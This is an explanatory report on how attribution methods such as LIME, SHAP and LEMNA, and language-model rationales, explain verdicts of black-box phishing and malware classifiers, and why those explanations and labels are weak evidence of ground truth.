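# Explanations of black-box security classifiers, and the risk of taking them for ground truth

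## Security classifiers, explanations and three kinds of ground truth

A security classifier is a model that scores an item (such as a file, email, web address or software package) for maliciousness and turns the score into a verdict, such as "malicious" or "benign". Mail providers, antivirus companies and corporate security teams run these models because far more items arrive than people could inspect. Many are black boxes. An outsider can submit an item and read the output, but the model's inner workings are unavailable or too complex to follow.

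Vendors and researchers therefore often attach an explanation to the verdict. It may be a ranked list of the words or file properties that moved the score, or a few sentences on why the system flagged the item. The explanation is either an estimate of what happened inside the model or a second model's description of the item, but readers can easily mistake it for ground truth.

### One reported email

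*A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (Sajad, 2025), a preprint by an independent researcher, runs six example emails through a phishing detector. One is a genuine security alert that warns of a new sign-in from an unknown device and asks the recipient to secure the account immediately by opening the official app. An employee could find such a message suspicious and report it.

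The detector first has to turn the text into features, which are measured properties that a model can take as input. *X-MAP* (2026), a spam and phishing system with a fairly traditional design, represents each message as 10,017 numbers: 7,000 for words and short word sequences, 3,000 for phrases, and 17 for structural properties such as the number of digits. Malware classifiers do the same with files. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 3.2 million files, represents each file as 2,568 numbers that cover properties such as file size, header fields and telltale text strings. Sajad's detector works more directly from the text. It splits the email into tokens (words and fragments of words) and feeds them to DistilBERT, a small language model with about 66 million parameters.

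The classifier outputs two raw numbers, *a* for phishing and *b* for legitimate, which a standard formula converts into probabilities. The phishing score is e^a / (e^a + e^b), which was 0.59 for the sign-in alert. A threshold then turns the score into a verdict. With two classes, picking the likelier one amounts to a threshold of 0.5, so the alert was classified as phishing. An operator who had set the threshold at 0.8 would have delivered the same email.

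The explanation began with LIME, a method that estimated which words had moved the classifier's score. The ten words it ranked highest included "your", "update", "security" and "account", which all pushed the score towards phishing, and "official", which pushed it the other way. A second language model, Flan-T5-Small, received those words and the verdict, and wrote the text for the user. According to that text, the email "uses urgency tactics suggesting a social-engineering attempt to capture sensitive information". Because the second model was given the verdict, its task was to supply a reason for a conclusion the classifier had already reached.

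Commercial mail systems have offered reasons for years, though mostly less detailed ones. Google (2012) began placing a brief explanation above each message in Gmail's spam folder. Spam Resource's *Gmail* (2025), a blogger's survey of one such folder, found nine different reasons in 30 days of spam. One was that the message resembled earlier spam, which doesn't explain what made the earlier messages spam. At Microsoft, automated and human graders examine the emails that users and administrators submit. Administrators used to get back little more than "Threats found" or "No threats found". *Submissions Response Using AI for Enhanced Result Explainability* (soumyamishra, 2025), a post on a company blog, announced that a language model would supply the reasons.

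### Who reads the result

*SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"; Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 300 papers on explanations in computer security and sorts the readers of those explanations into model designers, model users and adversaries. Designers, whom this report calls developers, want to know whether the model works as intended, and adversaries want to know how to get past it. Model users are a very broad class that includes both malware analysts and people whose email has been filtered out.

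An analyst can open the file, run it on an isolated machine, look up the sender's domain and overrule the classifier. An ordinary user mostly cannot, and Li and Gadyatskaya (2024) point out in *Position* that malware explanations usually consist of technical features such as system calls, which mean little to untrained readers. Nobody has studied either group much. Nadeem and colleagues found user studies in only 14% of cases, although more than half of the work they classified was meant to support users' decisions.

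### Attributions, rationales and summaries

The list of words for the sign-in alert is an example of attribution, which gives each feature a number meant to show how much that feature moved the score for this item. *SoK* (Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, 2022), another survey of the same kind, defines an attribution method formally as one that takes a model f and an item x = (x₁, …, x_N) and returns a vector of relevance scores for the features of x. Methods calculate these scores differently, and many do it by altering the input and observing how the output changes.

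Li and Gadyatskaya give the example of an Android app for which SEND_SMS, the permission to send text messages, contributes 0.8 to a malware verdict and a function that opens web connections contributes 0.2. The 0.8 describes the model's output, not the strength of the evidence against the app. A harmless messaging app, which needs to send texts, could receive the same 0.8.

A written rationale is an explanation in sentences, usually written by a language model. It is easier to read than a column of numbers, but it can be much less closely connected to the classifier, because the writer may have had the attributions, only the verdict, or only the item.

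Both of these explain a single verdict. Other methods summarise the whole model, for instance by listing the features that matter most across thousands of items, or by fitting a surrogate, a simple model such as a small decision tree that imitates the classifier and that people read in place of the classifier. A summary of the model can be useful without explaining a particular verdict. In Sajad's six examples, "your" tops the LIME list for every email that contains it, and always pushes the verdict towards phishing. Six emails are far too few to summarise a model, but if the pattern held over thousands, a developer would want to know about it. It still wouldn't explain why one of the six, a phishing email with "your" at the top of its list, was classified as legitimate.

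### Ground truth about what?

Machine-learning researchers use "ground truth" for the correct answer against which they check an output. For an explained verdict there are at least three candidates:

- The *true label* is whether the item is in fact malicious. The sign-in alert is not.
- The *true behaviour* is what the item in fact does or contains. The alert urges quick action and directs the reader to an official app. Its text has no link and no request for a password.
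- The *model's basis* is what in fact moved the classifier's score. For the alert, the LIME list is an estimate of this, and nobody has the answer key.

An investigator can establish the first two by examining the email, its sender and its attachments. Finding out what the model based its decision on requires experiments on the model, and those experiments will not show whether the email is a fraud.

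The explanations of the alert differ in how well they match each kind of ground truth. LIME's list may be entirely right about the model's basis, even though the alert itself was a mistake. The written rationale is wrong about the label. It is half right about behaviour, because the email does press for speed but does not try to capture anything. It has little support as an account of the model's basis, because none of LIME's ten words expresses urgency, and the list omits "immediately", which appears in the email.

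An explanation can also fail in the opposite direction. Another of Sajad's emails threatens to cut off a service unless the recipient replies with a name and part of a credit card number. The detector flagged it at 0.99, and the rationale pointed to sensitive financial terms and a sense of financial risk. The rationale was right about both the label and the behaviour, but it left out "your", which was again the top word on LIME's list. If LIME is correct, the system caught a real phishing email partly because of a pronoun, and the rationale gave the reader a more sensible reason than the actual one.

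### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it matches the actual basis for the model's output, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. This distinction is standard in research on language models, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that confusing the two is dangerous. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that plausibility also doesn't depend on whether the model is correct. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate text generator trained on explanations that people wrote, whose output is plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful. Flan-T5-Small in the phishing detector is similar, except that it receives the attributions, though nothing forces its sentences to follow them.

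The phishing email that got through shows how little a plausible explanation may convey. It was a polite note about a subscription renewal, with an attachment to review, and the detector scored it as legitimate at 0.71. The rationale was that it "appears routine and contains no social-engineering cues or suspicious tokens". The same rationale, word for word, accompanied two genuine emails, which scored 0.96 and 0.99. Sajad argues that explanations of such errors let readers see the model's reasoning and decide when to double-check. The lower score might do that, but it is hard to see how the rationale could, since it was identical for all three emails.

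Asking readers doesn't settle whether an explanation is faithful. In a pilot with 30 volunteers, Sajad's explanations averaged 4.34 out of 5 on whether they clarified the result, which measures plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue more generally that people cannot judge whether an explanation matches a model's reasoning, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. They also reject tests that compare explanations with features that human annotators marked as important, because those marks record what the model *should* have used.

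An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful to the model, and presumably the reverse is also true. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions that came with highlighted words and would make fewer mistakes, but none of the highlights would show how the model reached its prediction.

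The remaining tests are indirect. A tester can delete the words an explanation marks as important and check whether the classifier's score changes. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (2025) examines a language model that gives both a verdict and a rationale. The method masks words in the email to estimate how much each contributed to the verdict and to the rationale, then measures how similar the two sets of contributions are. Low similarity suggests that different parts of the email produced the verdict and the rationale. High similarity is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it appears, because two quite different computations can use the same words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about such tests, still describes faithfulness as an open validation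 problem, because each test rests on its own assumptions and the conclusions vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg expected no explanation to be perfectly faithful and proposed asking how faithful it is, for which model and on which inputs.

### Labels are estimates too

A careful investigation can often establish the true label of a single email or file. Nobody does this for three million files, so the labels researchers use for training and testing usually come from other detectors.

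Researchers commonly get labels from VirusTotal, a service that runs a submitted file through about 70 antivirus engines. It returns each engine's verdict but no overall label, so the researcher chooses how many detections make a file malicious. Joyce and colleagues required detections from five products with no known business ties to each other. They called a file benign if no product flagged it on a re-scan at least 30 days after its first submission, and discarded the rest. The waiting period matters because 6,315 files in their benchmark passed every engine at first and later drew enough detections to count as malicious. *MALET & Katalina* (2026), a dataset of Mac malware, likewise reports samples with zero detections that were later linked to malicious behaviour.

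Moving the threshold changes what counts as malware. *MH-1M* (2025), an Android dataset, follows earlier work by the same researchers, who built eight versions of their data, requiring from one to eight detections, and compared how well a classifier did on each. That comes close to choosing the definition of malware that is easiest to learn. *LAMDA* (2025), another Android dataset, shows that a strict threshold excludes a substantial share of potentially malicious apps, and that the remaining ones are easier to tell from benign apps.

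Training a classifier on the consensus of antivirus engines is also somewhat circular, because many of those engines use machine learning themselves. The classifier learns to agree with other classifiers, and any mistake the engines share is treated as ground truth.

*AndroTruth* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured shared mistakes of this kind, though on a narrower question. It collected 8,172 samples of Android malware whose family (the named lineage a sample belongs to) appears in a published technical report by a security company or independent analyst. It then ran two widely used tools, AVClass2 and ClarAVy, which reduce the engines' varying detection names to one family name. On 1,838 samples, the two tools gave the same name and the expert report gave a different one. The paper calls this "misleading consensus" and puts it at 25.38% of the 7,243 samples for which both tools named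 a family. As a share of all 8,172 samples, it would be about 22.5%.

In the paper's data, both tools were right on 55.71% of the 7,243 and agreed on a wrong answer for another 25.38%. They therefore agreed on about 81%, and roughly 31% of those shared answers contradicted the expert label. Agreement between the tools is weak confirmation, which is unsurprising because both use the same engine outputs.

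These are family labels for samples that are all malicious, so they don't measure how often a consensus mistakes a benign app for malware. The tools reported malicious detections for all but 37 of the 8,172 samples, so the engines did well at the simpler task of recognizing malware. A typical error was labeling the adware Ghostclicker as Hiddad, another family. Some conflicts may also be differences in naming, as when the tools assign the banking trojan Godfather to Cerberus, the family it descends from. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that expert reports can be wrong too, and that some may have relied on the same antivirus tools.

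Errors in the labels carry over to models trained on those labels. Bai and colleagues found that one malware family classifier reached 96.7% accuracy when trained on expert labels, but only 59.7% when trained on ClarAVy's labels and tested against the expert ones. A perfectly faithful explanation of the second model would accurately describe how it chooses a family name, even when that name is wrong.

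### The explanation as evidence

The recurring mistake is to treat an explanation as evidence for a verdict when it was computed from the model that produced the verdict. The employee who reported the sign-in alert sees "phishing" followed by a reason, which feels like a second finding that supports the first. But an observation supports a verdict only if it is more likely when the verdict is true than when it is false. Sajad's system produced a fluent reason for all six emails, the four it got right and the two it got wrong, so the mere presence of a reason doesn't help the reader judge whether a verdict is correct.

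An explanation can help if it points the reader to something outside the model that they can check. For example, an analyst can look up a suspicious sender domain named in a rationale, and the results are real evidence about the email. A separate model that reads the email without being told the verdict also provides a partly independent check, though it is as fallible as the classifier and may have been trained on the same labels. A reader who cannot look anything up has only the classifier's output as evidence, even with an explanation.

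## How LIME, SHAP and LEMNA explain a malicious-PDF classifier

LIME produced its list of words for the sign-in alert by running a small experiment on the classifier, and the design of such an experiment affects the result. In *LEMNA*, Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) compared two designs, LIME and their own method, LEMNA, on a classifier for malicious PDF files. They built LEMNA for security models. They discuss SHAP, now the best known of the three methods, only briefly and give no test figures for it.

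### 135 zeros and ones

PDF files can contain JavaScript, which attackers use to exploit flaws in the software that opens the file. Guo and colleagues took 4,999 malicious and 5,000 benign PDFs, trained their classifier on a random 70% and kept the rest for testing. They described each file by 135 features that earlier researchers had designed by hand from a PDF's metadata and structure, such as the number of JavaScript markers. They then changed every nonzero value to 1 so that a few features with large values wouldn't dominate the training. A file with one JavaScript marker therefore has the same value for that feature as a file with fifty.

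The classifier is a neural network with three hidden layers and about 19,000 weights. On some 3,000 test files, it missed 28 malicious ones and flagged 13 benign ones, an accuracy of 98.64%. Because nobody can tell from the weights why the network reached a verdict, LIME, SHAP and LEMNA treat it as a function f that takes 135 zeros and ones and returns a score between 0 and 1. They measure how the score responds when the inputs change.

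### LIME fits a line near the file

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which is short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". For a PDF with feature vector x, it works as follows:

1. Make many altered copies of x, each with a random selection of its features switched off. Guo and colleagues used 500. The copies are only rows of numbers, and nobody builds the corresponding PDFs.
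2. Submit each copy z to the classifier and record the score f(z).
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original: π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²). The width σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. Fit a linear model g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w₁₃₅z₁₃₅ that minimises the weighted squared error Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))², and allow only a small number of the w's to differ from zero.

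The remaining w's are the attributions. A large positive w for the JavaScript feature means that, among copies close to this file, those with JavaScript tended to score higher.

LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on any model that accepts queries. It can also expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on posts it had not been trained on. LIME's explanation of one prediction highlighted words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

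The main assumption is that a straight line describes the classifier well enough near the item. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that when a model is strongly non-linear even there, there may be no faithful linear explanation, and they suggested estimating how well the line fits and showing users the result. A second run also draws different random copies and can return different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) makes the more general point that fitting a LIME explanation introduces its own uncertainty, in addition to any uncertainty about the classifier.

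### SHAP shares out the score

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) takes SHAP's formula from game theory. In the 1950s, Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a payout among players who earned it jointly. SHAP treats the features as the players and the classifier's score, relative to a baseline, as the payout.

The method needs a value v(S) for every set S of features, defined as the classifier's expected output when only the features in S are known. If S contains just the JavaScript feature, v(S) is the average score over files that match this one on JavaScript. The attribution for feature i is then

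φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where M is the number of features and the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in the expected score when feature i becomes known. The first is the fraction of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. So φᵢ is the average change that feature i makes, over every order in which someone could learn the features.

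Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. The attributions and the starting value sum exactly to the score (local accuracy), a feature missing from the input gets zero (missingness), and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more (consistency). This is the main argument for SHAP over LIME, whose usual settings don't guarantee local accuracy or consistency. However, the attributions are unique only for a given value function v, and a different v can give different attributions.

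For the PDF classifier the sum runs over about 2 × 10⁴⁰ sets of features, so software has to approximate it. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP uses the same kind of regression as LIME with a different weight for each copy:

π(z) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ],

where k is the number of features left on and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. With 135 features, a copy that keeps one feature gets a weight of 0.0074, and a copy that keeps two gets 0.000056. The weights are symmetric, so a copy that *loses* one feature also gets 0.0074. LIME concentrates on copies that resemble the file, whereas Kernel SHAP gives equal weight to copies that have almost nothing in common with it. The complete file and the completely empty copy get infinite weight, which forces the attributions to add up.

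A neural network needs a value for every feature, so the software has to fill in the features outside S. It usually either takes values from a background set of other files, treating the features as independent, or takes them all from a single reference input. Either way, the classifier receives combinations of features that may not exist in real files, such as markers for obfuscated JavaScript but none for JavaScript.

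Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, object to this in both LIME and the practical versions of SHAP. They argue that these methods describe the model's behaviour across all possible inputs, whereas users want to know how it behaves on the kind of data it was trained for. Their objection is fair for ordinary data but somewhat weaker in security, where attackers deliberately craft strange files.

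Their alternative does not query the classifier. For each feature, it compares how common the file's value is among files that received the same verdict with how common it is among the others. This avoids creating impossible files, but a feature that the classifier ignores could still get a high score because it correlates with the verdict.

### LEMNA allows for bends and neighbours

Guo and colleagues thought LIME's assumptions failed for security models in two ways. One was that the boundary between "malicious" and "benign" can bend sharply near an item, so a single line fitted to 500 copies will cut across the bend. LEMNA therefore fits a mixture of K linear regressions:

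y = π₁(β₁x + ε₁) + … + π_K(β_K x + ε_K),

in which each β is a full list of feature weights, each π is that line's share of the mixture, and each ε is an error term. The fitting procedure alternates between assigning the altered copies to lines and re-estimating each line from its copies, until the assignments settle. LEMNA then picks the line that best matches the classifier at the original file, and ranks the features by that line's weights.

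The other problem was that features can depend on each other. Guo and colleagues' second application was a network that reads a compiled program as a sequence of bytes and detects where each function begins. In hexadecimal, one common opening is 55 89 e5, which tells the processor to save one register and overwrite it with another. The byte 89 means little without its neighbours, and a method that scores each byte separately can miss the pattern. LEMNA handles this with a constraint called fused lasso, which limits the total difference between the weights of adjacent features:

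|β₂ − β₁| + |β₃ − β₂| + … + |β_M − β_(M−1)| ≤ S.

When S is small, neighbouring bytes have to share nearly the same weight, so the explanation picks out whole runs of bytes.

Guo and colleagues set S, the limit on the differences between weights, to 0.0001 for the byte sequences and to 10,000 for the PDFs, because they considered the 135 PDF features relatively independent. The classifier's scores only range from 0 to 1, so a limit of 10,000 will almost never constrain the weights. On PDFs, LEMNA is therefore in practice a mixture of six ordinary regressions, and any advantage over LIME presumably comes from the mixture.

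### Methods that need the model's internals

Someone who has the network itself can calculate attributions from its weights and skip the altered copies. The simplest way is to take the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each input. But a network's units often saturate, meaning that they stop responding once their input is large enough, and the gradient can then be close to zero for a feature that matters a great deal. Integrated Gradients avoids this by choosing a baseline input b, moving in a straight line from b to x, and adding up the gradients on the way:

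IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + t(x − b))/∂xᵢ dt.

Its attributions sum to f(x) − f(b).

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score backwards through the network. In its basic form, it divides each unit j's share of the score, Rⱼ, among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions: Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ, where a is a unit's activation and w a connection weight. Although this formula contains no baseline, Lundberg and Lee, citing earlier work, describe the method as equivalent to DeepLIFT, which does use one, with every reference activation set to zero.

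If the baseline for a PDF is all zeros, then xᵢ − bᵢ is zero for every property the file lacks. Missing metadata can therefore never appear in the explanation, even if the classifier relies heavily on it.

### The fidelity tests

Guo and colleagues first measured how closely each fitted model reproduced the classifier's score for the file being explained. On PDFs the root mean square error was 0.1178 for LIME and 0.0264 for LEMNA. They describe LEMNA's error as an order of magnitude smaller in both applications, but for PDFs the ratio is about 4.5. (On the byte sequences it ranges from roughly 8 to 17.)

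A low error at one point is weak evidence that the weights are right. By the paper's formula, a mixture of six regressions on 135 features has 822 parameters, and LEMNA estimated them from 500 copies. A model that flexible can match a score even if its weights don't identify the features that produced it.

Three further tests check the selected features directly by altering an input for each test file and counting how often the classifier still gives the original file's label.

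- In the deduction test, they remove the selected features from the file. If the explanation is right, the label should usually change.
- In the augmentation test, they copy the selected feature values into a random file of the opposite class, which should usually take on the original file's label.
- In the synthetic test, they keep the selected values and randomise everything else, which should usually preserve the label.

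LEMNA did well at identifying the features behind the classifier's labels. Copying the values of five features it selected into another file gave that file the original's label in 75% of PDF cases. Keeping five selected features and randomising the rest preserved the label 85% to 90% of the time across the applications tested. LIME did about as badly on PDFs as choosing features at random. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the sparse feature vectors, which they say make the classifier's decision boundary too jagged for a single line to fit.

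If LIME's list for a malicious PDF is no better than a random draw, that is alarming for a popular method, but I would not generalise from it.

In the comparison, LIME used 500 copies per file, while Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 in their timing example. Guo and colleagues were also testing their own method. They give no numbers for SHAP, reporting only that it was very slow and did worse than LIME. Other researchers have since retested these methods on four security classifiers.

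Guo and colleagues also used the explanations to repair the classifier. For each misclassified file, they took the five features that LEMNA identified as responsible for the error, replaced them with random values, added the resulting examples to the training data and retrained the classifier. Missed malware fell from 28 files to 10 and false alarms from 13 to 5. They apparently took the errors from the same test files they used to measure the improvement, and they didn't try the procedure with randomly chosen features, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain was due to the explanations.

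### The same explanation for a right and a wrong verdict

The paper's appendix contains explanations for four PDFs. For a malicious file that the classifier caught, LEMNA's top five features were JavaScript markers (present), obfuscated JavaScript markers (present), and three properties of the metadata about the software that made the file (all absent). For a benign file that the classifier wrongly flagged, the top five features and their values were the same, in a slightly different order. A benign file that the classifier passed and a malicious one that it missed also shared all five features and values with each other.

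Guo and colleagues sensibly conclude that the classifier had learned a rule of thumb about JavaScript and failed on files that broke it. That conclusion is useful to a developer, but an analyst with one flagged PDF can't tell from the list whether the file fits the rule, and would have to read the JavaScript.

It is also unclear how the three absent properties got onto the list. Guo and colleagues say they created copies by randomly nullifying features, as LIME does. But setting a feature to 0 changes nothing if it was already 0, and the paper doesn't explain how such a feature could receive a weight.

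### A worked example with two features

Suppose a phishing scorer has only two features. A is 1 if the page's domain is new, and B is 1 if the page has a password form. The scorer gives these results:

| | No password form (B = 0) | Password form (B = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Old domain (A = 0) | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| New domain (A = 1) | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The page to explain has both features and scores 0.90. Take a page with neither as the baseline. If A comes first, it raises the score from 0.05 to 0.10, a change of 0.05, and B then adds 0.80. If B comes first, it adds 0.10 and A then adds 0.75. The Shapley values are the averages over the two orders:

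A = (0.05 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.40, and B = (0.80 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.45.

They sum to 0.85, which is exactly the difference between 0.90 and the baseline's 0.05.

Now suppose the baseline is an old domain with a password form, such as an ordinary bank login page. The flagged page differs from it only in A, so A gets 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75 and B gets 0. Both calculations are correct. The first explains why the page scored higher than, say, a news article, and the second explains why it scored higher than a normal login page. But a reader who sees a 0 for the password form without the baseline would probably conclude that the form didn't matter, even though removing it would cut the score from 0.90 to 0.10.

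Software often averages over many baselines, which makes the choice of baseline harder to see. *The Explanation Game* (2019) proves that a score computed against a set of references equals the average of the scores against each one. If half the background pages are like the news article and half are like the bank login, A gets 0.575 and B gets 0.225. Putting more login pages in the background set has switched the top-ranked feature from B to A.

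A LIME-style linear fit that weights all four possible pages equally has slopes of 0.40 and 0.45, the same as the first set of Shapley values. Its intercept is −0.125, so it predicts a negative probability for the page with neither feature. For the flagged page, it predicts 0.725, while the scorer gives 0.90. With proximity weights that halve for each altered feature, the slopes become 0.52 and 0.57. One component of a LEMNA-style mixture could fit a plane through the flagged page and its two nearest neighbours, with slopes of 0.75 and 0.80.

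| Method and setting | A | B | Predicted score for the flagged page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, baseline with neither feature | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Shapley, baseline with password form | 0.75 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Shapley, half of each baseline | 0.575 | 0.225 | 0.90 |
| Linear fit, equal weights | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.725 |
| Linear fit, weight halves per change | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Plane through nearest neighbours | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

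All six rows describe the same page and the same scorer. They differ so much because the scorer's formula is 0.05 + 0.05A + 0.10B + 0.70AB, and most of the score comes from the last term, which needs both features at once. A list with one number per feature has no entry for that term. Shapley values split its 0.70 equally between the two features under the first baseline and assign all of it to A under the second. None of the six pairs of numbers conveys the accurate explanation, which is that a new domain with a password form is suspicious but either one alone is not.

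The meaning of an attribution therefore depends on the baseline, the background data and the width of the weighting, which readers of a ranked list rarely see.

### Can SHAP rank features wrongly?

Most criticism of SHAP concerns its approximations. Since 2023, Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and colleagues have raised a more basic objection, that the scores can mislead even when calculated exactly. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) illustrates this with a model that has two binary features. When feature 1 is 1, the output is 1, whatever the value of feature 2. When feature 1 is 0, the output is −0.5 if feature 2 is 0 and 1.5 if feature 2 is 1.

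The item to explain has both features set to 1, so the output is 1. Only a change to feature 1 can alter that output. But the exact SHAP scores, averaged over all four possible inputs, are 0 for feature 1 and 0.25 for feature 2. In a second example, with three features, the one that determines the prediction again gets 0, and the two that don't affect it get 0.083 and −0.5. The group has also constructed examples with continuous and differentiable models, so the problem isn't confined to decision trees.

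The argument has three premises. First, by definition, a feature is *relevant* to a prediction if it belongs to some minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction when their values are held fixed. Here that set contains only feature 1. Second, a score of zero is supposed to mean that a feature has no influence on the prediction, and a nonzero score that it has some. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) quotes a 2010 paper by earlier proponents, who claimed that a feature with no influence gets a contribution of zero. Third, v(S) is the expected output, which the examples compute by treating all combinations of feature values as equally likely.

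The conclusion follows from those premises, and anyone can check the arithmetic. A defender of SHAP could most easily dispute the second premise. *The Explanation Game* also proves that irrelevant features get zero, but it counts a feature as irrelevant only if the model never responds to it, for any input. Feature 2 doesn't qualify, because it matters a great deal whenever feature 1 is 0. So the two results don't contradict each other. The critics show that SHAP's guarantee doesn't extend to features that are irrelevant only for the input being explained.

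The averaging result also explains why feature 1 gets a surprising score of 0. Its score is 0.5 against the baseline (0, 0) and −0.5 against (0, 1), and these two real effects cancel in the average. Against the other two baselines it scores 0, because it has the same value there as in the item. One could therefore reply that SHAP answers a legitimate question about departures from an average. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* anticipates this kind of reply and says it would be mystifying if any interpretation of such scores could stop them from misleading people. That seems too strong for a developer who knows what the average covers, but about right for an analyst who has only a ranked list and wants to know what triggered this alert.

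Another defence of SHAP, which Létoffé and colleagues quote from recent work, is that it has contributed to discoveries in many fields and that its founding paper had over 34,000 citations by May 2025. They answer, correctly, that popularity can't establish rigour. But nobody knows how often the problem occurs in deployed security classifiers. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) notes that the group's first evidence came from exhaustively enumerating small functions, which doesn't scale beyond a few features, and exact SHAP scores are still impractical to compute for all but simple models.

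### Corrected scores

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, attribute the problem entirely to v. They propose keeping the rest of the Shapley formula but replacing the expected output with a yes-or-no test, where v(S) is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. In their two-feature model, feature 1 now scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0. They prove that under this definition a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant in their sense.

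When the phishing scorer's threshold is 0.5, only a page with both features gets flagged, so neither feature guarantees the verdict alone and each gets 0.5. The correction removes the need for a baseline, but it makes the scores depend on the threshold. At 0.12, a password form is enough to get a page flagged on any domain, so B gets 1 and A gets 0, although the scorer hasn't changed. This is because the corrected scores explain the verdict, not the scorer's numerical output, which ordinary SHAP explains. The corrected scores also require the guarantee to hold for every combination of feature values, including combinations that no real file has.

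The 2024 paper also proves that the corrected scores are NP-hard to compute for some families of models whose ordinary SHAP scores can be computed exactly and quickly, so no efficient general method is known for them. As a faster alternative, the paper proposes running the existing SHAP software on a simplified model that outputs only whether the prediction stays the same. On six small decision trees, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of 112 inputs, and the alternative never did. But the alternative turns every model into a two-class one, which a malicious-PDF classifier already is, and earlier work by the same group had found misleading scores in two-class models as well.

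For larger models, the 2026 paper describes a tool, nuSHAP, that estimates the corrected scores by sampling. It checks each guarantee only against a sample of inputs, so for a model such as the 135-feature PDF classifier, "guaranteed" would mean only that the sample contained no counterexample. Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets, using an overlap measure from 0 to 1 that emphasises the top few features. Their claim of essentially no correlation overstates their results. Average overlap was close to 0 for a network that reads handwritten digits, about 0.4 on a spam dataset, and 0.84 for one of the decision trees. The low overlap shows that the two tools measure different things on most of these models. The better tool for a security analyst depends on whether the analyst wants to know what would have changed the verdict or what pushed the score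 above average.

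## Six explanation methods compared on four security classifiers

Guo and colleagues had tested LEMNA, their own method. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019), Warnecke, Arp and colleagues tested it again, with no method of their own in the comparison. They rebuilt the PDF classifier, added three more security models, and ran LIME, SHAP and LEMNA on all four, alongside three methods that use the network's weights. They also proposed criteria for judging explanation methods, some of which later researchers have adopted.

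### The systems and the methods

| System | What it examines | Network | Data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | Android apps, by their permissions, code calls and network addresses | Two hidden layers | 129,013 apps | 98.0% |
| Mimicus+ | PDFs, by the same 135 features as before | Two hidden layers | 10,000 files | 99.4% |
| Damd | Android apps, by their raw instructions | Convolutional | 2,123 apps | 94.9% |
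| VulDeePecker | Snippets of C and C++ code | Recurrent | 39,757 snippets | 90.8% |

The first three classifiers detect malware. VulDeePecker looks for programming mistakes that an attacker could exploit, so it labels code snippets "vulnerable" rather than "malicious". It misses about a fifth of the vulnerable ones.

Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation require access to the classifier's weights. A developer can use all six methods, but a customer or an outside auditor usually has only the classifier's outputs and can therefore use only LIME, SHAP and LEMNA.

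### Different top tens

Warnecke and colleagues first checked whether the choice of method matters. For two methods i and j, they took the k features that each ranked highest, Tᵢ and Tⱼ, and calculated the share that the two lists have in common:

IS(i, j) = |Tᵢ ∩ Tⱼ| / k.

A value of 1 means identical lists and 0 means no overlap. They set k to 10, assuming that an expert reads about ten features, and to 50 for Damd, where a single app can have hundreds of thousands of instructions. The lists differed considerably, and on VulDeePecker each of the six methods chose a different top ten.

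Bhusal and colleagues later trained a similar network on the same 135 PDF features and also got conflicting lists. Integrated Gradients and the closely related DeepLIFT returned the same ten features in the same order, but Integrated Gradients and LIME shared only one feature. LIME ranked the number of JavaScript markers first, while the Integrated Gradients list began with the positions of images in the file and contained no JavaScript features.

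A security expert with over ten years' experience looked at these lists and said they would use only the methods that put image positions at the top. This judgement of plausibility can't establish which list matches the network. As the previous section showed, two methods with different baselines can disagree and both be correct.

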